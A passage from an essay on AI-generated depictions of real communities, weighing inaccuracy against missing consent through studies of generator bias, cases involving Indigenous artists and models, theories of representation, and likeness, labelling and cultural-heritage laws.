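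Invented victims can also make life harder for real ones. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) reports the case of Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users decided from a photograph that he was an AI-generated scam, partly because his blanket had garbled words woven into it. People kept calling him fake even though he repeatedly posted proof that he existed. *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* (Driver) describes how, in November 2026, social media users shared a generated picture of a film crew at a flooded tent as proof that the media were staging Palestinian suffering.

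The people who made or spread that picture as real broke the rule against deception, and so do the scammers whom Ismail's accusers had in mind. Defenders of free depiction can fairly say that both cases call for enforcing their rule. But honest charities also contribute to the problem. Commenters in the East Anglia study looked for flaws even in labelled images, and people who have learned to do that will also look for flaws in a real man's blanket.

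Ismail wanted people to see him. Hannah Moysey, who advises charities on fundraising, worries that organisations are now so careful that they hold back stories people on the ground have chosen to share. In *Safeguarding and the responsibility to bear witness* (2026), she calls this a kind of paternalism and suggests giving affected people more control over what charities publish and on what conditions. An invented figure suits a survivor who wants to stay hidden, but a charity would have to find out whether she does before using one.

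## Whether the wrong lies in a bad picture or in missing permission

People often object to a generated picture of a community for several reasons at once, such as inaccurate clothing, lack of permission, and someone profiting from it. It matters which objection is most serious, because better generators will resolve only some of them. A well-researched Jarren would be fine if Bush Legend wronged Aboriginal people by caricaturing them, but no improvement if the wrong was that Mason asked nobody. Such a Jarren might be worse, because more viewers would believe he was real.

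At least four things could be wrong with an AI-generated picture of a real community. It may misrepresent the community. The generator may have been trained on photographs and artworks whose owners never agreed to that use. The character may seem to speak as a member of the community when no member is speaking. Members may also lose work they would otherwise have had modelling for the picture, painting it or presenting the programme. Greater accuracy would fix the misrepresentation but not the lack of consent for the training data, and it would probably make the loss of work worse.

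### What generators get wrong

Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, gave Sora vague prompts about the country's past, from the 1700s to the 1860s, to see what it would fill in. The same prompt returned nearly the same picture each time. The picture for "New Zealand in the 1700s" was an empty wilderness in the style of a nineteenth-century settler painting, with a few Māori figures as decoration and none of the gardens or fortified villages that Māori had built. Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa*, a summary of the finished study, adds that the pictures showed colonisation as peaceful and consensual.

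The prompt "a Māori in the 1860s" is a harder case. Sora returned a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak. Photographers did take such portraits, so a historian who checked the cloak might find nothing wrong. Hellmann objects that European photographers staged them and supplied the props, and that the 1860s were years of armed Māori resistance to a government that was confiscating land. The portrait can therefore mislead viewers about the decade even if every object in it is accurate.

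Hellmann concludes that defining a fair depiction is a political question as well as a technical one. If so, making the picture accurate and asking the community are less separate than they seem, because a company that wants an accurate generator still has to decide whose account of the 1860s to use.

The faults on Adobe's stock photo site were cruder. *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (Guenzler, 2025) described "Indigenous Australian" children who looked South-East Asian, a man in a headband with a Native American-inspired design, and captions that used the offensive word "Aborigine". A better generator and a competent caption editor could fix all of this, but they would not resolve the objection from Hannah McGlade, a Noongar woman and a senior Indigenous fellow at the UN human rights office, who called the use of AI-generated images as stock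 images "entirely inappropriate". Other advocates wanted Adobe to stop until there was consultation or consent. Adobe replied that it was exploring how to update its Reconciliation Action Plan, but did not explain how it had trained its AI.

In *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, Stasiuk and McMullan report that one generator showed an elderly First Nations man wearing a traditional Papuan headdress. They also ask how anyone can sell a picture as First Nations art when no First Nations person helped to make it, a question that would apply equally to a flawless picture.

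A generator can also leave a community out altogether, which is usually called erasure. Startup Daily reported that pictures of "an Australian mother" generated in 2024 included no First Nations woman unless the prompt asked for one.

Most of this evidence is examples that critics chose, so it shows that the faults occur but gives little indication of how often. There is also little academic research. A systematic review, *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025), found no peer-reviewed research on generative AI and Indigenous knowledges in higher education, and the reviewers had to loosen their criteria to have anything to analyse.

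### Whether newer generators have fixed it

Researchers documented these faults early by asking people from the communities depicted. In 2023 Rida Qadri and colleagues showed generated pictures of South Asian life to people from the region, who recognised an outsider's view of their cultures. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabled people who judged pictures of disability repeatedly found sad or lonely wheelchair users. In some pictures, the equipment was more visible than the person using it.

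*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The researchers ran 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled person reading a book", 20 times each on 17 generators, producing 119,680 pictures. On every generator, prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person mostly produced someone in a wheelchair. About 29% of American adults have a disability, but only about 12% have a mobility impairment, so most disabled adults in the United States do not use wheelchairs. The generators often gave blind people blindfolds. Older white women appeared almost 20 times as often when the prompt said "mobility impaired" as when it mentioned no impairment.

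Lichtenberg and colleagues also found that the pictures with wheelchairs and blindfolds scored highest on CLIPScore, a common automatic measure that uses a separate AI model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt. A developer who tunes a generator to raise these scores may therefore be rewarding the stereotype while believing that the generator is getting better at following instructions.

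The study has two weaknesses. Its two commercial generators, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, date from 2025, and generators have improved since. AI models also did all the judging, and no disabled person rated a picture. Human judges might have disagreed with the software. When Tian and colleagues compared two older generators on pictures of people with mental disorders, their software rated Stable Diffusion XL's pictures as more negative, while people thought DALL·E 3's were worse. DALL·E 3 drew more detailed scenes, which could carry more stereotypes.

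Improvement has also been uneven. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. They scored each version by its average distance from an even split of men and women, so a higher score is worse. The scores were 28.9, 31.5, 32.5 and 29.1, and the share of white faces rose from 56.7% to 62.0%. The title is a little harsh on the newest version, which came closer than the others to the real share of women in each job. But that version dates from 2024, and the study concerns gender and jobs, so it is weak evidence about how a 2026 generator depicts the Hopi.

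Correcting pictures without regard to context can produce new faults. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) argue against it in *Back to the Communities*, citing Google's Gemini, which once responded to requests for Nazi soldiers with a racially diverse group. They also ran workshops with 59 people from 19 countries and found disagreement within communities as well as between them. No generator can satisfy everyone in a community that disagrees about what a good picture looks like.

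A community may also want more than images without mistakes. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) gives the example of blind people in Kenya, who want braille displays drawn correctly but also want to see blind students in schools and careers, because many Kenyans think that educating them is pointless. This second wish is about which true things to show, so it fits partly with the view that the wrong lies in a bad picture and partly with the view that a community should have a say.

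### Training on work that nobody offered

A generator might become excellent at depicting a community by learning from the community's own photographers and artists without asking them. Museums and musicians post recordings of taonga pūoro (traditional Māori instruments) online to preserve and share them. Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (2026) reports the worry that developers will collect these recordings and their systems will then produce similar sounds. This complaint becomes stronger as the imitation gets closer. ArtsHub's *First Nations intellectual property vs AI* makes a similar point about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art, stories and languages, and calls the result a cultural harm as well as an economic one.

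The experiences of two Pacific artists show the difference between objecting to a bad picture and objecting to missing permission. Someone fed work by the Tongan artist Lucid Luca into an AI tool and reposted the result, which had softer features and lighter skin. The Coconet's *The Cost of “Just Playing with AI”* recounts that the same thing happened to a piece celebrating Pacific women by Gillian Dueñas, a Chamoru artist. The lighter skin in the copy of Luca's work is an error that a better tool would avoid. Dueñas complained that the copy of hers "severed me from my own storytelling", which a perfect copy would also have done.

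These cases involve copying a single artwork, so they don't show that a generator trained on hundreds of millions of photographs wrongs a community each time it depicts a member. A developer that took material without asking could also put that right by licensing the material, without anyone having to approve individual pictures.

Sometimes nobody disputes that the artist had permission. The painter Mark Anthony Jacobson makes "Woodland A.I." from his own paintings. Jacobson (2026), in *Explaining what you don’t see*, presents it as a creative breakthrough, and his gallery's site calls it a new form of Indigenous art. Leaders of the Yawanawa, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, have worked with the artist Refik Anadol on AI-driven abstract art since at least 2023, and a new collaboration was due to open at Art Basel Miami Beach in December 2026. According to Di Liscia (2026), in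 *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol on AI Art?*, many people say that the technology itself threatens Indigenous lands and the environment. Improving the picture or signing an agreement would not resolve that objection.

### Answering as a member of the group

A language model can write in the first person as a member of a community, which a picture can't quite do. *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation* (McMaster, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) studied what generative AI tools wrote when told to answer as an Australian First Nations person. Four researchers analysed their own reactions to the answers, a method called collaborative autoethnography. They found that the answers were superficial and culturally insensitive and merged many peoples into one. Four people's reactions can't show how common these faults are. But the researchers also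 describe the instruction itself as problematic, and better answers would not resolve that objection.

The main quantitative evidence comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four language models to answer from the perspective of each group, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of the members or the outsiders.

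One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Each identity had 24 comparisons, covering six measures for each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave its opinion of immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border, though people with impaired vision presumably have views on immigration that aren't about eyesight.

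Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text, where outsiders discussing a group mention its identity at least as often as members do. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which reduces variety. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions, fewer than people did. Raising the setting that controls randomness didn't help much, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Giving the model a name typical of a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to what members said.

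White people had the most lopsided result on that question, with 23 of the 24 comparisons closer to outsiders' imitations. If inaccuracy were the whole wrong, this would suggest that White Americans are the main victims, which few would say. Wang and colleagues argue that the same error does more harm to groups that others have long spoken for, such as disabled people, whose relatives and carers have often pressed for treatments when disabled people themselves wanted accommodation.

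Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023, so their results come from systems that companies have since replaced. They predicted that newer models would share the faults as long as developers trained them in the same way, and made no claim about models trained on text that records who wrote it. They also argued that even if a model could match people's answers exactly, a researcher who used it would still have to justify leaving the people out. They allowed some uses, such as pilot studies or research that would distress participants.

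A label can stop readers from believing that a community member is speaking, but it does not address the objection to the refugee avatar Amina, that refugees should speak for themselves. Outsiders can talk about a community without replacing it. For a talk about the AIAI project, the University of Leeds team planned to send two non-Indigenous researchers, who would have the other team members' permission to speak and would play recordings of some of the artists.

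### Members who lose work

Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old model and artist from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada, says she now competes with computer-generated models for jobs. She told Ha-Shilth-Sa (*Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, 2026) that some contracts ask models to let the client make AI versions of them for a flat fee. A model who signs has consented, but she may have little idea where her likeness will appear. Morgan-Banke imagines finding herself in a diaper advertisement two years later.

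Morgan-Banke also draws formline, a style of the Pacific Northwest coast in which a continuous line connects the parts of a design. She calls the AI version "formline vomit". Her sister Bayja, a full-time illustrator, says AI art takes jobs from an already small pool. Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, said much the same about Adobe's stock pictures, and The Coconet reports that Pacific businesses are using AI-generated logos in Pacific styles, often without hiring Pacific artists. Nobody quoted in these reports has measured the losses.

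Defenders of free depiction can say that competition isn't a wrong. An outside photographer who wins a commission also takes work from a local one, who had no right to the commission. This seems correct, but the complaint is much stronger if the competitor learned the style from the local artist's work and paid nothing for it. The argument about lost income therefore depends heavily on the argument about training data.

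The loss of income is also hard to explain as the result of either a bad picture or missing permission. A perfect generated model competes with Morgan-Banke more effectively than a clumsy one, and she would still be out of a job if a council approved the picture. Only the shared-authorship view directly addresses this loss, and only when the people who share in the work are also paid for it.

### Eight test cases

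Suppose a tourist board publishes a lifelike generated picture of an invented woman dancing at a real community's harvest festival. The dance is public and belongs to an identifiable tradition, so Janke's protocol would ask for written consent. The community has a council that most members accept. The picture is "accurate" if members would find no mistakes in it, "permitted" if the council agreed to it, and "not permitted" if nobody asked the council. It is "labelled" if viewers learn that it is AI-generated.

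| The picture | Permission is required | Make it with the community | Communities may refuse | Free unless it deceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, permitted, labelled | Acceptable | Acceptable if members helped decide what to show | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Accurate, permitted, unlabelled | Acceptable to the community, but the council can't consent for viewers | As above, if members also had a say about the label | Acceptable to the community | Wrong |
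| Accurate, not permitted, labelled | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the community has refused such pictures | Acceptable |
| Accurate, not permitted, unlabelled | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the community has refused such pictures | Wrong |
| Inaccurate, permitted, labelled | Acceptable if the council knew about the mistakes | Acceptable if members chose to show it that way | Acceptable | Acceptable unless it stirs up hatred |
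| Inaccurate, permitted, unlabelled | As above, but viewers may complain | As above, if members also had a say about the label | Acceptable to the community | Wrong |
| Inaccurate, not permitted, labelled | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the community has refused such pictures | Fair game for criticism, but allowed unless it stirs up hatred |
| Inaccurate, not permitted, unlabelled | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the community has refused such pictures | Wrong |

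Accuracy matters surprisingly little in the table. Under the free-depiction view, the verdict changes with the label, and under the other three it changes with permission. A mistake alone does not make the picture wrong under any of the four views, even though most of the research measures mistakes. This summary is slightly unfair to followers of Young, who would condemn some inaccurate pictures even if they were labeled. Supporters of permission also care about mistakes, which are one of their reasons for wanting outsiders to ask.

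Many public controversies fall in the bottom rows, where nearly everyone agrees. In February 2026, an online news article about *The Ancestors*, an album by the Cree singer Donita Large, ran an AI-generated picture of an Indigenous woman under a headline with Large's name. According to Native News Online's *Indigenous Artist Donita Large Speaks Out* (2026), the woman had darker skin than Large, a second figure behind her wore a beaded headpiece, and no caption said that the picture was AI-generated. Large objected to all of it. Her case can't show which fault was decisive, because the picture had all of them and Large herself could have been pictured instead.

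People who think the wrong lies in bad pictures have to accept an accurate, labelled picture that nobody permitted, while people who think permission is required have to reject it. Their positions reverse for an inaccurate, labelled picture that the community's council approved. The experience of the Indigenous artists who enjoyed using Midjourney but disliked most of its pictures comes fairly close to this second case.

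### Evidence that could decide it

If the wrong lies in a bad picture, complaints should fade as generators improve, even if developers still ask nobody for permission. People who object to a picture should also be satisfied once someone corrects it. If the wrong lies in missing permission, people should keep objecting to good pictures, and some should object before seeing the picture. McGlade's objection to stock images, the McMaster group's objection to the instruction, and Dueñas's complaint about the copying are of this kind.

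Complaints in the press are a poor sample of a community's views. People who don't mind a picture rarely write to a newspaper about it. People who do mind may complain first about an error, such as the wrong headband, because a company can't dispute it, even if they are really angry that nobody asked their permission. Press complaints may therefore exaggerate both how many people object and how much they care about accuracy.

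A better test would be an experiment in which researchers show members of one community good and bad pictures of it, telling some that the council had approved the pictures and the artists had agreed to the training, and others that nobody had asked permission. If people's judgements depended on the quality of the pictures and not on permission, that would be good evidence that the wrong lies in a bad picture. A defender of free depiction could still reply that an objection to a harmless picture is only an offended feeling, and a survey couldn't settle whether that is true.

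Almost all the objections above that would still apply to a perfect picture are about copied art, training material used without payment, or replacing people who could have spoken or worked. They do little to show that an outsider needs permission just to draw an invented member of a community.

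## Who can consent on a community's behalf

Someone has to be able to grant permission, review depictions or refuse them on a community's behalf. A company that wants permission before its image generator depicts a people's harvest dance must decide whom to ask and how far to treat the reply as the community's decision.

### Councils, advocacy groups and neither

Some communities have bodies that can decide for their members. The Hopi have an elected tribal council. Australian native title law requires a group that wins recognition of its rights in land to set up a corporation to hold or manage those rights. Members usually know how such a body reaches decisions and whom to hold responsible for a bad one. But its mandate may not cover everything an outsider wants it to approve. For example, a corporation that members set up to bargain with mining companies doesn't automatically have their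 permission to decide about AI-generated pictures.

Other communities have only organisations that campaign for them. Blind Americans have had two rival ones since 1961, when the American Council of the Blind split from the National Federation of the Blind. The Council sued the US Treasury because blind people couldn't tell banknotes apart by touch, and won in a federal appeals court in 2008. The Federation opposed the suit, arguing that it misinformed the public about what blind people can do. Blind people led both organisations, and their dispute was partly about how blind people should appear to others. A deployer that consulted only one might never learn that the other disagreed.

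The disability movement has worked out which organisations to listen to. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguished organisations *of* disabled people, which are governed by disabled people and have mostly disabled members, from organisations *for* them, which anybody may run. The convention requires governments to consult disabled people through organisations of disabled people. That duty doesn't authorise any organisation to consent on behalf of, for example, every blind person in Kenya.

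Refugees, poor people and most diasporas have neither a council nor an organisation with a wide membership. Some refugee camps have elected leaders, but a leader in a camp in Chad can't speak for a Syrian family in Berlin. Poor people rarely see themselves as members of a group defined by poverty. Tibetans in exile elect a parliament, though Tibetans in Tibet can't vote for it. Other diasporas have only a few cultural associations, which many people in the diaspora have never visited.

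This is awkward for any norm that depends on a council's consent. Charity appeals mostly show refugees and poor people, the groups such a norm helps least.

### Authorisation and resemblance

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished two meanings of "representative". A lawyer represents her client because he authorised her to act for him, even if she is nothing like him. The people in an opinion poll represent the electorate because they resemble it, although no voter chose them. Pitkin called this second kind of representation "descriptive".

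A good sample of a community will show what its members think of a picture, but someone who merely resembles the members can't commit them to anything. Pitkin pointed out that people can be held accountable for what they do but not for what they are. If a company's only Aboriginal employee looks at a picture and sees no problem, the company has one well-informed opinion. Recording it as Aboriginal consent would be unfair to her and to everyone else.

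Authorisation has a weakness too, because someone can hold it and still act against the people he represents. In Thomas Hobbes's theory, which Pitkin discusses, subjects authorise a sovereign once, and he represents them from then on however badly he treats them. A chairman who sells a community's likeness to a stock photo company without telling anyone may also have full formal authority. Pitkin concluded that representing people means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". By that standard, it matters whether members can find out what the chairman agreed to and reverse it.

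The political scientist Jane Mansbridge gave resemblance a better defence than Pitkin did. She argued in 1999 that it matters when an issue is so new that nobody has campaigned on it. In her example, from 1993, the US Senate was about to renew a patent held by an organisation of Confederate descendants on an emblem that included a Confederate flag. Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black senator, objected so forcefully that the Senate reversed itself. The flag hadn't been an issue in her election, and most Black Americans couldn't have voted for her because they didn't live in Illinois, but she knew what the emblem meant to them.

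AI-generated pictures are a new issue for most councils. Members elected for their views on housing may have no settled opinion about image generators, and an unelected younger artist may understand the question better. She is a good person to consult, but the council would still have to authorise any agreement that binds the community.

### Who ends up speaking

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), by the philosopher Linda Alcoff, begins with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over", saying that her writing disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

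Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what listeners take the words to mean and whether they believe them. Privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often strengthened the hierarchy between them, even when they meant well. But Alcoff rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves. That rule would leave those who can't safely speak with nobody to defend them, and people can't really follow it, since anyone who describes her own life describes other people too. Alcoff wants speakers to examine why they want to speak, remain accountable for what they say, and consider its effects.

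Alcoff's advice gives a deployer reason to be suspicious of a spokesperson who is easy to find and happy to agree, and reason not to drop the matter when a community has no spokesperson. For example, an AI company should listen to an aid worker who says its pictures of refugee children are degrading, even though she has no mandate from the children.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, worries about spokespeople who belong to the community they speak for. His book *Elite Capture* (2022) is named after a development studies term for the best-connected people in a village taking aid meant for everyone. Táíwò thinks the same happens to attention and the right to speak. In an earlier essay, he describes a writer who offered him her notes for a story she had dropped because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor, and he doubted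 that deferring to him would do much for Black people who never meet journalists.

When a company invites "community representatives" to a meeting, those who answer will tend to speak English, have a decent internet connection and be able to spare an afternoon. They may want what their neighbours want, but the company cannot tell that from the meeting.

Táíwò recommends judging such arrangements by what they achieve for people who take no part in them. When lead was poisoning the water in Flint, Michigan, he writes, residents needed the lead removed far more than they needed outsiders to centre their experience. This standard fits some of the wishes communities have about pictures. If blind Kenyans want to be shown in schools and careers because it might help blind children get an education, the pictures should be judged by whether they help. The standard fits a sacred dance less well. An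 elder who forbids a picture of the dance isn't predicting bad effects, so a deployer can't overrule him by showing that there won't be any.

### What a rating stands for

AI developers usually collect people's views as ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that the raters can play. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to pictures, for example when 200 members of a community rate a generated picture of their festival and most of them dislike it.

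On the extension model, raters stand in for a developer who has no time to look at every picture. They should guess what the developer would say, and the developer can ignore wrong guesses. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and when they hired raters they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On the extension model, the 200 members' dislike matters only if the developer shares it.

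On the evidence model, ratings help the developer learn facts or find out what the community thinks. For a factual question, such as whether the dancers are wearing the right sash, a few experts are more useful than a crowd. To learn what the community thinks, the developer needs a representative sample. Disregarding good evidence is irrational, but the developer may weigh it against other evidence and go ahead anyway.

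On the authority model, the developer has to change the picture because the raters decided it should be changed, even if the developer thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature.

Most developers would like to describe community ratings as an exercise of authority, but this model's conditions are the hardest to meet. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has any authority just from doing the job, so a company that designates one member as the community's rater gets an informed opinion at best. For raters to have authority, he argues, they must be a random or representative selection from the population, and the designers must consent to being bound by them.

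Both conditions are sensible, but they don't seem sufficient when the raters are meant to decide for a community. A random sample is what Pitkin meant by resemblance without authorisation. Coyne relies on philosophers who think that people chosen by lot can have authority over the rest, as a jury does. But juries work under laws that the public partly controls. A company that recruits the sample, writes the questions and can end the contract has only handed over some of its own power. It can promise to obey the 200 raters, but it can't give them the right to speak for the other members, who never heard of the exercise. Only the community can do that, by appointing the raters or at least accepting the way the company chose them.

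Coyne's distinctions also help outsiders check what a company has done. If it removed raters who disagreed with its own staff, it was using the extension model, even if it publicly claimed otherwise. The wording of its questions matters too. A company that asks "Would most people in your community find this offensive?" is seeking evidence, whereas one that asks "Should the system be able to produce this?" is seeking a decision. Developers often check quality by measuring how much raters agree. That makes sense for questions with a right answer, such as one about a sash, but it would penalise a community whose members honestly disagree, as they did in the workshops run by Kiden and colleagues.

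Averaging raters' votes can also hide the most important result, as when 70% approve of a picture but nearly all the women are among the 30% who don't. Majority rule is a reasonable way to settle a dispute among people who have agreed to it and who will face other votes that they may win. Raters who see one batch of pictures and never hear from the company again haven't agreed to majority rule and won't have later votes to win.

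Coyne warns about "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that outsiders made the decisions while it keeps most of the control. A deployer could then answer complaints about a picture by pointing to the community's own raters. One way to check for this is to ask for a case where the raters stopped something the company wanted to release.

### One people, two governments

Two bodies claim the authority to decide for the Wet'suwet'en, a people in British Columbia. Elected band councils, which exist under Canada's Indian Act, govern reserves, while hereditary chiefs, who take their titles at feasts, lead clans and houses. When the company Coastal GasLink wanted to run a gas pipeline across Wet'suwet'en territory, it signed agreements with five of the six elected councils, but the hereditary chiefs refused consent. They held that the councils' authority stopped at the edge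 of the reserves and that the land in question belonged to the houses. In early 2020 police arrested people who were blocking the route, and supporters blocked railways across Canada.

Both sides could make a good case. Members had elected the councils, and many members wanted the jobs. The hereditary chiefs' system was far older than the Indian Act, and hereditary chiefs had brought the land case in which Canada's Supreme Court explained Aboriginal title in 1997. A few Wet'suwet'en women with hereditary titles formed a coalition that favoured negotiation and took money from the pipeline company and the provincial government. Other hereditary chiefs later stripped them of their titles. The women may well have been sincere, but once the company had funded the coalition, the company's opponents had no reason to treat it as independent.

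A similar dispute could easily arise over pictures. For example, one village's elected council might commission generated pictures for a tourism campaign, including a feast with masks and crests, and the hereditary chiefs might ask the deployer to stop. The deployer's worst response would be to pick whichever body gives the answer it wants. The next worst would be to let anyone's objection block everything, since a Wet'suwet'en illustrator might then be unable to generate a picture of an invented grandmother.

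A better approach is to sort the pictures by subject. Crests belong to particular clans and houses, so the chiefs of those houses should decide about them, and the council's approval adds little. A picture of an invented guide in a rain jacket beside the river uses nobody's crest, and the village council is a reasonable judge of how the village should advertise itself. The chiefs also have authority over pictures of the feast, even if the artist leaves out the crests, because their titles come from the feast.

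Sorting pictures by subject means taking a position on who governs what, which the two bodies dispute. In May 2020 the governments of Canada and British Columbia signed a memorandum recognising that the houses held Wet'suwet'en rights and title. Elected chiefs protested that the governments had left them out. A deployer would be taking a position with much less knowledge than those governments had. It should publish which body it followed on which subject and let either body challenge the choice. It should also pay both bodies for their time or neither, whatever they answer.

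If the two bodies still disagree about the feast, the deployer has no permission and should leave feast scenes out of the campaign while they talk. It can add them later, but it can't recall a picture of a mask from everyone who has copied it. A remaining dispute is a weaker reason to leave out the guide in the rain jacket, and there the deployer has to decide for itself and take the blame if it is wrong.

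### Laws that protect one person's likeness

Most new laws on AI-generated likenesses avoid the problem of representation by giving rights to individuals. The best-known proposal is an amendment to Danish copyright law, which the government announced in June 2025 and at first planned to bring into effect on 31 March 2026. It would let people demand the removal of realistic AI-generated imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire.

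In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. A narrower federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, already makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice and likeness, and can apply to makers of software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies.

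New York's Fashion Workers Act addresses something close to Koyah Morgan-Banke's worry about signing away her likeness. Since June 2025, it has required a model's separate written consent to a digital replica, covering the replica's scope, purpose, duration and pay. Morgan-Banke works in Canada, so the law probably wouldn't help her.

All these laws require a complaint from a real person. An Aboriginal person could use them against Bush Legend only if he could show that Jarren was a copy of him.

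### The duty to label

The European Union's AI Act regulates how people present AI-generated content, whether or not it copies anyone. Unlike this report, the Act calls a company that develops a generator and puts it on the market a "provider", and a person or organisation that uses one professionally a "deployer". Article 50 requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work.

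The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. It isn't obvious that this covers Jarren, an invented man from no particular nation. A regulator could decide that it doesn't, because he resembles no existing person, or that it does, because he appears to stand in an existing landscape beside an existing species of crocodile. A charity's picture of invented victims in a real famine is a clearer case, because it appears to show a real event. Article 50 also requires a provider to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, so an avatar like Amina would need a notice in Europe.

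New York has one of the few laws that plainly apply to faces belonging to no real person. Since June 2026 it has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which it defines as generated figures that look human but aren't recognisable as any real performer. The law covers only advertising, and the penalty for a first violation is $1,000.

Neither law gives the depicted community any role. A regulator enforces the labelling duty on behalf of viewers, and a labelled picture complies even if every member of the community objects to it.

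### Laws that name communities as holders

A few countries give rights to communities themselves. Panama's Law 20 of 2000 lets Indigenous peoples register collective rights in their dress, music, dances, designs and other traditional creations. Their general congresses or traditional authorities apply for the registration, so the law settles in advance who speaks for the community. The best-known example of a people covered by the law is the Guna, whose women sew layered cloth panels called molas. In 2019, after Guna representatives protested, Nike cancelled a shoe that used mola patterns but that it had presented as a tribute to Puerto Rico. Publicity may have influenced Nike more than the law did, since Panamanian law has limited force over a company in Oregon.

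Mexico went further in January 2022, with a federal law that recognises Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples and communities as the owners of their cultural heritage. Outsiders need a community's free, prior and informed consent to use that heritage commercially, and the law provides for fines and prison terms. Critics complained that Congress hadn't properly consulted the peoples concerned. In August 2025 Adidas apologised in person to the Zapotec town of Villa Hidalgo Yalálag for a sandal that resembled its traditional huaraches. There was little doubt about whom to apologise to, because the design was tied to a particular town with its own authorities.

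New Zealand has a much narrower law about one haka, or ceremonial dance with chanted words. The Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014 requires certain public uses of *Ka Mate* to name Te Rauparaha as its composer and a chief of the Ngāti Toa people, but it gives Ngāti Toa no power to refuse those uses. Kenya has protected communities' traditional knowledge and cultural expressions since 2016. Because its law is about groups with a shared culture or ancestry and the traditions they hand down, blind Kenyans would have great difficulty using it.

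| Law | Who can enforce it | Does it cover an invented member of a community? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark's proposal (2025); NO FAKES Act (US bill, 2025); Tennessee's ELVIS Act (in force) | The person imitated, or in some cases heirs or licensees | Only if the figure is recognisably a real person |
| EU AI Act, deepfake disclosure (applies since August 2026) | Regulators | Arguably, but it requires only a label |
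| New York's rule on synthetic performers (in force since June 2026) | The state | Yes, in advertisements, but it requires only a notice |
| Panama's Law 20 (2000) | Indigenous peoples, through their congresses or traditional authorities | Only registered elements, such as dress or designs |
| Mexico's heritage law (2022) | Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples and communities, with state agencies | Only the heritage the picture uses |

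Like the argument from common ownership, the community laws cover what a people has made or handed down, but not a generated face. Under Panamanian law, a picture of an invented Guna woman might need the Guna congress's consent if she wears a mola blouse, but not if she wears a plain shirt.

### Australian law and the committee on AI

Australian law protects parts of Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) but does not enforce it as such. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) cites a statement by IP Australia, the government's intellectual property office, that ICIP is not a legal right. Parliament of Australia's *The commercial opportunity of protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property*, from an earlier inquiry, found that copyright and trademark law protect ICIP so little that people can often misappropriate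 it legally.

Copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so, as Okely explains, a generator can imitate a design that is hundreds of years old without infringing copyright. Museums and archives often ask communities for "cultural clearances" before they use old material, but Hudson found in 2006 that it was unclear how to obtain these, how to word them and what legal effect they had.

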